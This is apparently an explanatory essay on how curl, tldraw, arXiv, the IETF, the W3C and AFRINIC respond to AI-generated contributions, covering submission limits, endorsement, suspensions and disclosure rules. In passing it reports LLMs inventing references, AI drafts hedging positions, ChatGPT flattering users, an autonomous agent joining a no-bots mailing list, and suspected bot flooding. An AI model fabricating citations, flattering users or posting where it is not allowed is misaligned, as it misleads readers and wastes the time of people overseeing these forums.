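tldraw described its closure as temporary until GitHub, the site that hosts its code, gave maintainers better controls. GitHub already let them restrict a project for up to six months to people who had contributed before, or to accounts more than a day old. In February 2026 it added two settings without a time limit. One turns pull requests off entirely, and the other allows them only from collaborators, the people who have permission to change the project's code directly.

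The collaborators-only setting does roughly what tldraw used a script to do. It has no equivalent of Ghostty's list, so a project that wants to admit one promising stranger would have to give that person permission to change its code. None of these settings filters pull requests by their content.

GitHub's system for private security reports also had gaps. curl moved its reports there when the bounty ended and left after a month. One complaint in Stenberg (2026), *curl security moves again*, was that a project couldn't publish an invalid report and mark it as invalid. curl relies on publishing invalid reports, partly to discourage more of them.

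### The newcomers a closed door keeps out

Neither tldraw nor Ghostty appears to have published figures on how many hours it saved or how many good contributors it lost. The lost contributors would be hard to count.

curl's records give an idea of how many people are at stake. More than 150 people wrote changes that curl accepted in 2025, and almost 100 of them were contributing for the first time, according to Stenberg (2025), in *A curl 2025 review*. The release of September 2026 had 43 authors, 29 of them new. If curl had closed pull requests to outsiders, it would have lost about two-thirds of its authors in each case. The loss in code would have been much smaller. Only thirteen people wrote ten or more changes in 2025, and most of the year's 3,400 probably came from them.

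The larger loss would come later, because a project that closes its pull requests can't make the bet on newcomers that Loris Cro calls "contributor poker". tldraw has a company behind it and can hire people, but a volunteer project needs another way to find its next maintainers. Ghostty's introductions provide one, though only for people willing to ask.

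## arXiv: one standard for papers and another for penalties

arXiv, the largest preprint server in the world, carries papers in physics, mathematics, computer science and related fields. Like Ghostty, it wants somebody to vouch for newcomers, but it leaves this to established authors in the newcomer's own field. This endorsement rule is one of four that arXiv introduced or tightened between October 2025 and October 2026, while submissions rose steeply.

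### Moderation without peer review

arXiv's moderators are volunteers with advanced degrees in the subjects they cover, and they see submissions before the public does. In CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026), arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, explains that a moderator usually glances at the title and abstract, often knows the people involved, and lets the paper through. An established author's next paper normally passes unless something raises a concern, while new authors get a closer look. Moderators put a smaller share of papers on hold, for instance because they belong in another category or are "completely deranged rubbish".

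For established authors, this is close to a default-accept rule. But arXiv has wide discretion to decline a paper that lacks originality, interest or careful preparation, and moderators don't give authors feedback. An author can appeal, although arXiv sometimes requires a journal to accept the paper first. The standard of proof for refusing a paper is therefore low, and a moderator can refuse a paper they consider worthless without deciding whether an AI wrote it.

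Greg Morrisett, a member of arXiv's board, told FQxI, a physics institute, that people sometimes cite arXiv papers "as gospel" although nobody has reviewed them.

arXiv also allows AI use. Authors must report any significant use of text-generating AI, and they may not list an AI tool as an author. Each person who signs a paper takes full responsibility for all of it, however the authors produced the text.

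### Twice as many papers in two years

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The figure for September 2025 was about 26,000, so growth sped up from roughly 26% in the first of the last two years to 55% in the second. The September 2026 papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, about one for every four or five submissions.

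Some of this growth is welcome. Submissions had already doubled between 2016 and 2024, and Boboris notes that AI tools speed up parts of real research. But arXiv also reports a rise in papers of narrow scope, studies split into several articles, and dense AI-written text.

Moderators used to skim ten to fifteen abstracts a day. Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv in 1991, told Data & Society, a research institute, that polished but meaningless papers can be impossible to spot without more careful reading. He thinks LLMs could even make good prose a sign of bad work.

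Reading some papers closely can add more work than the extra papers do. Suppose a glance takes two minutes and a closer read takes half an hour (both times are invented). Glancing at every paper submitted in September 2026 would take about 1,350 hours, twice as long as in September 2024. Reading one paper in ten closely would add another 2,000 hours. In July 2026, CERN Courier (2026) reported that arXiv was rejecting a growing share of papers and that the number on hold was rising even faster.

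arXiv's four changes assign the burden of proof in different ways:

| Date | Applies to | What someone must show |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Review and position papers in computer science | The author must show that the paper has passed peer review |
| January 2026 | People new to a field on arXiv | The author must find an established author to endorse them |
| May 2026 | Authors suspected of not checking AI output | A moderator must document "incontrovertible evidence" |
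| October 2026 | Everyone who submits papers | Nothing, but a third paper in the same month has to wait |

*Changes to arXiv's rules, October 2025 to October 2026.*

### Review articles and position papers

A review article surveys other people's research, and a position paper argues for a view. *Attention Authors* (2025), arXiv's announcement of 31 October, requires both kinds to complete peer review at a journal or conference before arXiv's computer science section will consider them. Authors must send proof of acceptance, and arXiv will probably reject papers submitted without it, according to The Decoder.

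arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month. In its explanation, which HKUST Library reproduces, it noted that LLMs had made papers "fast and easy to write", especially those without new results. It also described the change as stricter enforcement of an existing rule, since it had never officially accepted these papers as a matter of course.

The burden of proof applies to a whole class of papers, so a leading researcher who spends a year writing a survey by hand must produce the same proof as someone who generated one in an afternoon. In return, nobody has to guess whether an AI was involved, and no author is accused of using one. The moderator checks an acceptance notice instead of reading a long survey that referees elsewhere have already read.

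Peer review can take months, which matters most for a position paper on a current dispute. Some good surveys may also never be published in a journal. Avasthi (2026), an advocate of open science, objects that arXiv is becoming a journal by accident.

An acceptance notice is also imperfect evidence of quality. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper from 2024 and 2025 at three leading conferences on language technology. Nearly 300 papers that referees had approved cited at least one work that doesn't exist, and half of these were from a single conference in 2025. But referees seldom look up every reference, and they may be much better at judging whether a survey is worth reading, which is closer to what arXiv wants to know.

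### Who may submit for the first time

Until 21 January 2026, an email address at a university or other reputable research institution was enough to submit a first paper to arXiv. Since then, first-time submitters have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field (Library Learning Space, 2026). People who had already posted in the section they were submitting to were exempt. Ralph Wijers, who chaired arXiv's editorial council, said the change was an attempt to stop a growing number of fraudulent submissions.

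arXiv still endorses some newcomers automatically. Its *Math Endorsement* page lists two conditions, an institutional email address and a claim to be an author of a paper that a co-author has already submitted. A doctoral student who has published with a supervisor can meet both, but an independent mathematician with the same publication and no institutional address has to ask someone for a personal endorsement.

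Here the burden of proof concerns the person rather than the paper, so even an excellent first paper needs an eligible author to vouch for whoever wrote it. One endorser is enough, which makes the standard low, but meeting it depends heavily on whom the writer knows. A student can ask a professor, while someone outside a university may have to write to strangers.

An independent researcher made this complaint in *Open Letter* (2026), arguing that the system structurally disadvantages some groups. The researcher had sent arXiv six questions about how it runs endorsement and suggested a provisional route in which arXiv's staff or moderators would review such papers. After the researcher disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, arXiv replied that it "cannot make exceptions". By the researcher's account, arXiv never addressed the substance of the criticism.

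That is one side of one case. arXiv generally answers that people without an endorsement can post papers on their own websites or submit them to journals, and that endorsement costs far less than peer review, which helps keep the service free. But physicists often read new papers only on arXiv, so a paper on a personal website may have hardly any readers. The proposed provisional route would help these authors but add work for the people the rule is supposed to relieve.

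### A year's suspension for unchecked AI output

On 14 May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chaired arXiv's computer science section, announced that authors would lose access to arXiv for a year if their submission contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check an LLM's output. Given such evidence, he wrote, "we can't trust anything in the paper" (post reproduced in FlowingData, 2026).

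References to papers that don't exist can count as such evidence, as can remarks the model has left in the text, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers from an experiment. The economics blog Economist Writing Every Day gives the example of a chatbot offering to change the summary it has just written. Wikipedia's speedy deletion rule G15 relies on almost the same evidence, and both rules treat the failure to check, not the use of an LLM, as the offense.

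A suspension involves several steps:

1. arXiv's detection software flags a suspicious paper, or a reader complains about one that is already online.
2. A moderator documents the problem.
3. The chair of the relevant section confirms it, and arXiv then imposes the suspension.
4. The authors can appeal.
5. After a year, they can ask arXiv to reinstate them.

Particle News reported the requirement for two people to agree, and also that suspended authors could afterward post only work that had passed peer review. Sigurðsson described a milder condition to CERN Courier in July, saying that arXiv asks for peer-reviewed work "in a number of cases", depending on the reason for the suspension, and usually lifts the requirement after three such papers.

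The moderator bears the burden of proof for suspending authors, and the standard is much higher than for declining a paper. A moderator who finds a doubtful reference in a manuscript can still decline it just because it is dull, but to suspend its authors, the moderator has to establish that the reference is fictitious and that nobody checked it.

As on Stack Overflow, the stricter standard suits the harsher penalty. If arXiv wrongly suspends four co-authors who would each have submitted three separate papers that year, up to twelve more papers are delayed or lost. The peer-review condition can then delay each later paper by months. This probably hurts a doctoral student looking for a first job more than a professor with a long publication list.

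arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible, including those who never touched the bibliography. That gives everyone a reason to read the whole paper before signing it. The rule assumes that they agreed to be authors, however, and fraudulent submitters sometimes add people without asking. arXiv treats this as serious misconduct by the submitter. If the paper comes from a collaboration of thousands, arXiv leaves it to the collaboration to find and discipline whoever posted it without permission, though it may suspend that person as well.

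An invented title shows that nobody looked up that reference, which is good reason to doubt the others. It is weaker support for Dietterich's inference about the whole paper, because the authors may still have checked a proof or an experiment carefully. The penalty is easier to defend as a way to make authors check their references than as a judgment on their results.

### How many references don't exist

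In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), including Ginsparg, tried to measure how often scientific papers cite works that an LLM has invented. They collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers published from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from arXiv, the biology server bioRxiv, the social science and law server SSRN, and a sample of peer-reviewed articles in PubMed Central.

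Software first searched two large databases of academic papers for the titles and found 95.1% of them. An LLM then removed entries that probably weren't academic works, such as news articles, and helped extract the remaining titles more accurately. Finally, the researchers searched Google Scholar for the titles still missing.

Some real references fail all these searches because they are obscure or badly formatted. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured the share that failed before LLMs came into wide use and counted only the later increase as invented. On arXiv, that increase had reached 0.39% of references, or about one in 256, by August 2025. Across the four collections, they estimated 146,932 invented references for 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued for the rest of the year.

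The increase seems linked to LLM use, because the rate was higher in subfields where abstracts showed more signs of it, with a correlation of 0.44, and individual papers followed the same pattern. The increase could in principle have another cause, such as authors citing more obscure sources. Zhao and colleagues regard their total as a lower bound because they counted only titles that don't exist. They didn't count citations of real papers that don't support the claim, which were far more common on Wikipedia than citations of nonexistent sources.

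arXiv also gave the researchers 30,981 manuscripts that its moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in these were invented, 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. Moderators don't check reference lists systematically, so they were presumably rejecting these papers for other faults that tend to occur alongside fake references. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of the invented references passed moderation. If these figures describe the same period, the rejected manuscripts contained only about 6% of all references but 21% of the invented ones. Moderation was therefore much better than chance at excluding them, but it still let most of them through.

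Peer review doesn't reliably remove invented references. Zhao and colleagues found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained them, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

### Can arXiv enforce the penalty?

Invented references are spread thinly over many papers. The share of arXiv papers in which up to a tenth of the references couldn't be found rose by 3.6 percentage points over the study period, while the share in which at least half couldn't be found rose by only 0.1 points. A penalty aimed at a few of the worst manuscripts would therefore leave most of the invented references in place.

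Applying it to everyone would be a huge job. If 3.6% of the papers submitted in September 2026 contained an invented reference, that would be about 1,450 papers. If a moderator and a section chair spent a combined half hour documenting and confirming each case, the work would take about 730 hours a month, before appeals. Newer chatbots may invent fewer references, but more authors use them, so the current number could be higher or lower. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) quotes an expert, Richardson, who shared this worry about scale and added that arXiv's mission is to share research quickly and freely, not to check its quality.

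Software can find papers that may warrant a penalty, but it can't establish whether one is deserved. The study's first database search failed to find 4.9% of references, more than five million, and most of those were real works or weren't academic references at all. A failed search is therefore weak evidence against any particular author. But arXiv could treat it as Wiki Education treats a detector's flag, and hold the paper until the author supplies a link to the missing source or a scan of it.

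Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that there are plenty of possible detection tools, but that the hard part is testing and deploying them, because they quickly become outdated as AI changes and authors adapt.

The study gives some support for scrutinizing newcomers more closely. Zhao and colleagues looked at the last-named author on each arXiv paper with invented references, who in many fields is the senior one. These authors had published 62.1% fewer papers by 2022 than those on comparable papers. Small teams also had higher rates of invented references than large ones. But these are averages, and they don't show that any particular newcomer is careless.

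The same authors had caught up with the comparison group in yearly output by 2025. An endorsement rule applies only to newcomers, so it has no further effect on someone already admitted who now produces papers much faster. The suspension and the monthly limit do apply to them.

### Two papers a month

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has allowed each person to submit at most two new papers per calendar month. It also allows each person no more than three papers in process at a time, a limit that dates from 2024 according to theHigherGeometer (2026), a poster on a mathematics forum. Moderators had previously decided case by case whom to slow down. The monthly limit covers all subjects together and counts rejected papers, but it applies only to the submitter, not to co-authors. Revisions have a separate limit of one a week after a paper's fifth version.

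Boboris calls the policy a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Dietterich defended it as a matter of fairness. He said a fairly small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up so much of the moderators' time that good papers could wait "for days or weeks" (Gault, 2026).

Nobody has to prove anything under this rule, and a third paper waits until the next month however good it is. The rule could still improve what arXiv receives. Someone with six manuscripts, two of them good, has a reason to send those two, because even a rejected paper uses up a place that a good one could have taken. This works only if authors can tell which of their papers are good and care about sending those.

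Avasthi's main objection is that arXiv blames a small group but restricts everyone. A laboratory that finishes three papers at once, a student posting thesis chapters or an author with a conference deadline may have to wait. A paper mill, a business that mass-produces papers for sale, can avoid the limit by rotating its submitters, although this is somewhat harder because each new submitter needs an endorsement. telescoper (2026), an astrophysics blogger, expects large collaborations to rotate submitters too. arXiv advises co-authors to coordinate who submits, so the limit is a nuisance for most teams. It is a more serious restriction for people who work alone, who include many unaffiliated researchers.

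Avasthi also disputes that a human should look at every submission, and would rather have software test whether a paper's statistics can be recomputed from its data. Papers that came with data, code and a record of AI use would move quickly, and others would wait. This would put a production burden on authors that is easy to meet for honest computational work but suits a theoretical essay less well. The proposal also depends on tools that Sigurðsson says are laborious to test and soon obsolete.

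arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the limit's first month, 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The total might have risen further without the limit, and one month is too short to judge it. But if 1,000 people had each been sending five papers a month, cutting them to two would remove 3,000 papers, about 7% of September's total, and at the past year's rate of growth other submissions would replace these in about two months. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) likewise presents limits on what reviewers receive as a way to gain time. The limit could still help moderators if the papers it removes are the ones that take longest to assess.

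### Other preprint servers

In November 2025 SocArXiv, which publishes social science, stopped accepting new papers about AI, including proposals for AI models, tests of them and theories about AI's future. Cohen (2026), its director, writes that the pause lasted about three months and that moderators still accepted some empirical research on AI in society case by case. SocArXiv wanted to reduce its moderators' workload, encourage these authors to publish elsewhere and gain time to write an AI policy, which it released in March 2026.

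The pause required little judgment because a paper's topic is much easier to establish than who or what wrote it. But it was a crude filter, since moderators would have turned away a careful, human-written test of a language model while putting a machine-generated paper on housing through the usual checks. Like curl's month without security reports, the pause mainly delayed good work, although a three-month wait harms a paper about a fast-changing technology more than it harms most papers.

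In the study of invented references, the rate by August 2025 was 1.91% on SSRN, nearly five times arXiv's, and 0.21% on bioRxiv. The comparison is rough, and moderation may not explain the differences. Social science papers had some of the highest rates whichever server they were on, and the researchers took SSRN's references from a separate database because they couldn't obtain the full papers.

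## The IETF and other standards bodies: disclosure without a means of enforcement

arXiv's moderators see every paper before the public does. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the standards that let computers communicate over the internet, doesn't screen proposals for quality before they appear. Anyone may post an Internet-Draft, and anyone may discuss it on the IETF's open mailing lists. In early 2026 participants began to complain about messages that seemed to come from LLMs. They spent much of the ensuing debate on whether to make contributors disclose AI use, although nobody had a reliable way to catch those who didn't.

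### Easy to post, hard to get adopted

An Internet-Draft has no official standing and expires after six months unless updated. If a working group, the engineers who handle a particular topic, adopts the draft, the group develops it and it may become an RFC, a document in the series that contains the internet's standards. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Standards Participation*, Nottingham's slides for the IETF's July 2026 meeting, the chairs declare a "rough consensus" instead of counting votes, and nothing is final until Last Call, the closing period for objections.

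Drafts are therefore posted by default, but the burden of proof is on whoever wants the group to adopt one, and a draft lapses if they persuade nobody. This keeps most weak proposals out of the standards, but people still have to spend time reading them. A message that a chatbot wrote in seconds takes up ten hours in total if 200 subscribers each spend three minutes on it.

Nottingham writes that AI-generated drafts are flooding working groups and that some participants appear to be partly or fully autonomous bots. The slides give no figures, and nobody seems to have published a count of such drafts or messages. Internet-Drafts are public and dated, so a researcher could at least compare how many first-time authors submitted, and how many of those drafts working groups adopted, before and after ChatGPT's release.

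The effort of writing a draft used to suggest that its author was serious. Since it no longer does, Nottingham asks whether groups should give drafts less weight until they have agreed on what the technology is for. A proponent would then have to show that a problem is worth solving before anyone studied a forty-page solution. This would also delay an expert with a finished design, but probably not by much compared with the years a standard can take.

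### The February 2026 debate

Nick Hilliard, a participant in several working groups, started the debate on 7 February with a message to the IETF's general discussion list. He described badly thought-out emails that looked pasted from an LLM, followed by oddly polite replies when somebody pointed out the mistakes. He worried that experts who write by hand would burn out answering people who could reply within seconds. He asked whether the IETF had guidelines on using LLMs constructively. John Levine, a longtime participant, thought it did not.

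Bob Hinden liked the idea of requiring authors to disclose when they had used AI tools to write an Internet-Draft, but not when they had used them to write an email. Levine expected that the people whose drafts suffered most from AI would lie about using it. Some wouldn't know enough English to understand the rule, and others might have employers who paid them a bonus for each RFC. He wasn't against asking, but said that "we need to be prepared for noncompliance".

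Brian Carpenter proposed asking authors only whether they had used AI to produce a draft, yes or no. He would leave the rest to the normal process, because working groups already know how to deal with rubbish. Christian Huitema asked what counted as AI-generated. An author might refine a prompt many times, ask an LLM to improve a finished draft, or accept its suggested ending for each sentence. Carpenter replied that the IETF couldn't reasonably ask for such details. Without them, the question is easy to answer, but a "yes" could mean anything from corrected grammar to a specification that no person had read.

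Carpenter compared the answer to a patent disclosure, which participants also have to interpret for themselves. But someone who hides a relevant patent from a standards body may later have trouble enforcing it in court, while hiding the use of a chatbot carries no similar penalty. The IETF could reject drafts over AI use, but George Michaelson warned that this would need careful definition and probably a way to appeal.

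If Levine is right about who would lie, careful authors would be more likely than careless ones to disclose their use of AI, as with compliance with bans on AI-generated code. A reader who skipped every draft with a disclosure would then miss much of the good AI-assisted work and still receive many of the careless drafts.

### Copyright, and help with English

The copyright worry resembled the one that led QEMU to refuse AI-generated code. Phillip Hallam-Baker argued that the IETF might be unable to accept AI text because whoever wrote the prompt has no idea whether the output infringes. Levine thought this was an excellent point and said the IETF had been lucky to avoid objections from outsiders over borrowed material. He also recalled the "clean rooms" in which companies once wrote software equivalent to IBM's without looking at the original. Independent creation is a defense in copyright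 law, but he didn't know whether it covers a model that trained on the original.

Michael Richardson concluded that the safest course was to decline all help from AI systems. Carpenter asked how the IETF could do that, since it can only ask contributors not to use them. A ban would be as unenforceable as a disclosure rule, and it would give contributors a stronger reason to lie about using AI.

A ban would also remove help that many participants need. Hilliard himself listed overcoming the language barrier among the good uses of LLMs. APNIC's *The emerging role of AI in governance discussion* (2026), a blog post from the organization that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, points out that internet governance takes place overwhelmingly in English, a second language for many participants. Disclosure would let readers avoid AI-assisted text, but those who did would miss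 some useful ideas.

A participant who thinks in Chinese and translates with an LLM may have done all the technical work, but their email can look much like one from someone who did none. Asking which part of the work the AI did is therefore more useful than asking whether AI was used.

### Farrell and Feng's draft

In one such encounter, Chong Feng had used AI to express ideas in English, and Stephen Farrell recognized the style and stopped reading. The two then wrote an Internet-Draft together, which is the IETF's most detailed discussion of the problem. *Dealing with LLMs in IETF Discussions* (Farrell and Feng, 2026) covers emails, slides and online comments, but not the text of drafts and RFCs.

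Farrell lists signs of AI use such as excessive praise for the previous message, stock phrases and "walls of text". He is more disturbed that people who rely on these tools seldom ask what others meant. He suspects the tool picks a likely meaning and treats it as certain. He argues that a reader who can't tell whether they are talking to the sender can only treat the message as spam. He concedes that this won't work if AI use becomes common or harder to spot.

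Feng describes a workflow in which AI does a good deal but doesn't decide what to say:

1. An AI assistant scans the mailing lists for relevant threads, and Feng reads the original messages.
2. Feng forms a position, sometimes asking the AI for the strongest counterargument.
3. The AI writes an English draft.
4. Feng checks whether it expresses the intended position, often asks for several revisions, and sends the final text personally.

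The third step can go wrong without any reader noticing. Feng finds that the AI tends to hedge between positions even when its user has chosen one. If many participants accepted such drafts, a chair might see more agreement than there was.

Feng justifies the workflow with the principle that humans originate ideas and AI carries them out, and claims that AI will never be able to originate anything. That claim is doubtful, and it is hard to reconcile with Feng's admission that an AI's counterarguments sometimes change the position. But the practical advice doesn't depend on it, because a participant who can't explain a position can't defend it in a working group.

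Farrell and Feng tentatively recommend that people form their position before using AI, check that the output represents it, and always be open about how they used the tool. They also want it to be acceptable to ask a sender on the list about AI use, provided the question isn't an accusation. This would put a light production burden on the sender, who would have to describe how they wrote the message. An LLM could write that description too, but the sender would find it harder to keep up the pretense over months of discussion and in meetings.

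Feng and Farrell disagree about whether it would be good if AI-assisted messages no longer showed signs of AI. Feng thinks such a message could simply be a better expression of the author's view, while Farrell thinks readers need those signs to decide whom to trust.

Another participant on the list said a ban wouldn't work, and someone else feared that declarations of AI use would become so common that nobody reads them, like cookie banners. Newcomers are the least likely to know about any policy. One suggestion was to publish guidance that people could give to their AI agents, and Nottingham has already written some. His instructions allow the agent to draft a message, but a person must send it, understand it and be able to defend it. The instructions could help careful users who install them, but they don't limit anyone else.

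The draft was still an individual proposal when Farrell and Feng updated it on 6 August 2026, and Farrell does not expect it to become an RFC. Its full conclusion is "It's too early to say really," and its firmest recommendation is that the IETF should develop guidelines.

### Who answers for an RFC

A separate group that sets policy for the RFC series has been discussing AI use in the documents themselves. Carpenter (2026) proposed in *Guidelines for Assignment of RFC Authorship* that authors remain entirely responsible for AI-generated content, including any intellectual property problems, and that nobody may list an AI tool as an author. Using AI to correct grammar or translate text would count as ordinary editing. If AI created a substantial part of the document, the authors would normally disclose this in the acknowledgements.

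This distinction answers much of the objection about English, but authors must still judge what is "substantial", and nobody else can easily check their judgment.

Carpenter had written that authors "must" disclose. On 5 June he marked the clause as an open issue, and on 9 June he softened "must" to an expectation. The 9 June version still leaves open whether to include the clause at all. Levine had said repeatedly that asking for disclosure was fine, but that requiring it would involve much more work than the group should take on soon. Carpenter argued that readers might want to know, and supported this with a labelled answer from ChatGPT below his signature. According to that answer, most people want disclosure but often trust a text less once they see the disclosure, even when the text is unchanged. Levine declined to log in to read the conversation and remarked that ChatGPT is tuned to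 flatter its users.

If the chatbot summarized the research correctly, each side has an argument, because readers want the information and authors have reason to fear that readers will misuse it.

Carpenter asked for a decision on adopting the June version, but it was still an individual draft later that month. The August version, *Principles and Guidelines for Assignment of RFC Authorship* (Carpenter, 2026), replaced "artificial intelligence" in the summary with "software tools" and put more emphasis on responsibility for the content. Even if the group approves the guidelines, each body that publishes RFCs could set its own variations.

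Some older rules apply to AI text. Contributors must follow the IETF's copyright and patent policies, and a document needs the approval of the body that publishes it. IETF (2025) also drafted a policy on moderating disruptive participation, which would be easier to enforce than a disclosure rule because a moderator can see that someone has sent thirty empty messages without knowing how they wrote them.

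### The W3C: advice for people and a ban on bots

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, has gone slightly further than the IETF by publishing official advice. Its Advisory Board's *Use of Large Language Models in Standards Work* (March 2026) recommends LLMs for demonstrations, tests, editing and thinking up names, and makes each person responsible for their own output. The board considers LLMs unlikely to help define something that doesn't exist yet, because the relevant discussions may have taken place recently in emails or meetings.

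The board also warns against giving an LLM information confidential to W3C members, particularly when using a free product. The IETF has less need for such a warning because its drafts and mailing lists are public.

The document gives the board's views, and neither the W3C nor its members have endorsed it, so its suggested safeguards are not binding. Carpenter's draft cites the AI-generated text guidelines of IEEE, a professional association that also publishes standards, as an example of a stricter policy.

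On 5 April 2026 an openly autonomous AI agent called Morrow introduced itself on the mailing list of the W3C's Credentials Community Group, which works on digital credentials. It proposed a record of what an AI agent had done when issuing a credential, and asked whether existing work already covered the problem. Andrieu (2026), a member of the list, asked who could remove the agent and wrote to it asking it to unsubscribe. It replied that it had. The chairs had been trying to remove it but were having trouble with the moderation tools.

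The group already had a rule against bots on the list, so it did not have to decide whether Morrow's question was any good. Removing the bot wasn't easy, but recognizing it was, because it had disclosed that it was a bot. If its operator had given it a human name and a plausible biography, it might have stayed for months.

Participants can also suspect the wrong people. In a February message quoted by Rowat (2026), Manu Sporny wrote that members of the group had privately wondered whether some newcomers were bots. They weren't, and Sporny had met some of them.

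Three days after Morrow's message, Alkhraishi (2026), one of the chairs, asked members to choose an interim policy. All three options kept LLMs and agents off the mailing list. For work on specifications, the first option banned both, the second allowed both with disclosure and human review, and the third allowed LLMs under human review but no autonomous agents. Alkhraishi's main argument for keeping them off the list was that people shouldn't have to read what nobody took the time to write. But he also noted that many members struggle with English, and a strict ban would remove help on the list, where they have to argue their case.

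Participants in standards groups sign intellectual property agreements so that nobody can help design a standard and later demand payment for a hidden patent. Quin (2026) pointed out that a bot can't sign one, however well it writes, and suggested that whoever sends a bot should have to be a participating member. The group would then have somebody to hold responsible, and agents could still contribute useful ideas.

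| Document or group | Status | Disclosure of AI use | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farrell and Feng, on IETF messages | Proposal | Always be open about it | The sender |
| Carpenter, on RFCs (June version) | Proposal | Expected if AI created a substantial part | The authors or editors |
| W3C Advisory Board | Advice | Nothing binding | Whoever produces the work |
| W3C Credentials Community Group | Ban on bots in force; other rules under discussion in April | Required for specification work under one option | A person who reviews the work, where AI is allowed |

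*AI rules and proposals at the IETF and W3C in 2026.*

### Objections in bulk

AI-generated objections could do more harm than AI-generated drafts. A group can ignore a draft, but a plausible objection to a nearly finished document needs an answer, since the chairs are supposed to consider its merits. The proponents may have to spend days showing that a problem raised in a few paragraphs isn't real.

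The best-documented case comes from AFRINIC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in Africa. It isn't a standards body, but its community also makes policy by rough consensus on an open mailing list. In July 2026 a proposal about naming a type of network routing record had reached Last Call. Hytham El-Nakhal, a co-chair of the policy group, reported that some opponents had coordinated, and possibly used AI, to produce repetitive, hollow and sometimes irrelevant messages.

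Ben Roberts, another participant, believed fully automated bots were very likely responsible. He described several anonymous accounts that supported one another and posted near-identical essays, with paragraphs repeated word for word. This is good evidence of coordination but weaker evidence of bots, because people can also copy and paste. El-Nakhal recalled similar behavior in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, though at a slower pace. Nobody appears to have established who ran the accounts or how many people were involved.

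In a message quoted by Burns (2026), Mike Silber suggested that the senders might have wanted to create the impression of widespread dissent, or to annoy other members into leaving, which would make the process easier to capture.

Rough consensus offers some protection against the first tactic. If fifty accounts make the same argument, the chairs should give it no more weight than if one person had made it. It offers none against the second, because the messages still take up people's time. Roberts said that some members had already stopped following the discussion. If the remaining members then agree, the chairs may declare a consensus that would not have held if everyone had still been taking part.

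Other participants thought the focus on AI was a mistake. In Burns (2026), *Writing tools*, Nonjabulo Sphilile argued that rules should address flooding, impersonation and excessive repetition, and that AI assistance alone should not create a presumption of misconduct. Mike Burns agreed that moderators should act against flooding but didn't care whether AI had written an argument. As of 20 July, Burns had not seen anyone use AI to flood the list.

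A conduct rule suits this problem better than a disclosure rule, because a group flooding a mailing list under false names is unlikely to disclose that it uses a chatbot. But moderators still have to decide whether a reworded objection contains something new, and an LLM can reword one endlessly. Silber wanted clearer criteria so that nobody could accuse the moderators of taking sides.

Lu Heng, another participant, proposed using AI to group repeated arguments and pick out new ones, with every decision open to appeal. For example, 100 subscribers would need a total of 300 hours to read 60 messages at three minutes each. If those messages contained only four distinct arguments, a ten-minute summary could reduce the total to about 17 hours. But the AI might merge a valid objection with a similar but mistaken one, and only the person who raised the valid objection would notice.

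In-person meetings are another defense, because anonymity is hard to keep up face to face. El-Nakhal noted that AFRINIC's participants can match faces to email addresses at meetings, and people in the IETF debate made a similar point. But a rule that gave weight only to people who attend would exclude many of the people open mailing lists were meant to include.

### Errors that outlast their authors

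A flaw in an RFC is harder to correct than a mistake in Wikipedia, which an editor can fix within a minute. The IETF doesn't rewrite an RFC after publishing it, so correcting a serious flaw can require a new document, another round of consensus and updates to every affected product. Some devices never receive updates. Elena Lape, who co-wrote the W3C board's advice, says in W3C's *Advisory Board publishes Position Statement on AI in Standards Work* that decisions about web standards can affect billions of people for years. APNIC adds that regulators often rely on RFCs, so an error may spread into legal requirements.

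Carpenter's draft would make authors responsible for a document's contents over the long term. But he also notes that new people often revise an old RFC after its authors have stopped participating, so the authors may not be available to answer for it.

In the earlier formula, *D*, the harm done by accepting a bad contribution, is very large for standards. Suppose a good proposal is worth 100 hours of work, a bad one causes 10,000 hours of trouble if it becomes a standard, and a proper check takes 20 hours. Checking is then the best option when a proposal has between a 20% and a 99.8% chance of being good. Above that range, it is better to accept the proposal unchecked. Below it, experts would do better to leave the draft unread, so many poor drafts could lead them to ignore good ones by unfamiliar authors.

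There is apparently no documented case of an AI-generated error reaching a published RFC or W3C standard. That is mildly reassuring, but such an error might take years to be found, and without disclosure nobody would know that an AI had made it. Several rounds of review probably catch many errors, but even standards written entirely by people contain flaws that experts missed.

The IETF's traditional motto is "rough consensus and running code". Nottingham quotes Jon Peterson, who considers both parts under threat from LLM-assisted participation. Working code used to show that someone believed in a proposal enough to spend weeks building it. An LLM may now write that code in an afternoon, which makes it weaker evidence of commitment. It can still show that the specification is clear enough to implement, especially if two teams independently write programs that can communicate with each other.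 But those programs can work together and still share a security flaw that is in the specification.

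## Mathematics and theoretical computer science: when a computer can check the proof

A computer can check a mathematical proof more completely than it can test a standard. If an author writes a proof in the language of a *proof checker* such as Lean, the program checks that every step follows from earlier ones. The result is the same whether a professor, a stranger or an AI wrote the proof.

### What Lean does

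To prove a theorem in Lean, an author states it in code and derives it from definitions, axioms and theorems that Lean has already accepted. Lean reduces the derivation to elementary steps, and a small core program checks each one against the rules of logic. If an author writes "sorry" in place of a missing step, Lean accepts the gap for the time being but warns that the proof is incomplete.

Most of the rules described so far rely on a contributor's record, or on a guess about AI use, because examining the work itself takes too long. But anyone can check a formal proof by running Lean. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that people therefore don't need to take OpenAI's word for its result on the equations of fluid flow. In the break-even formula, *c* is close to zero when the only question is whether the proof is correct, so a presumption against machine-generated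 proofs would save almost nothing.

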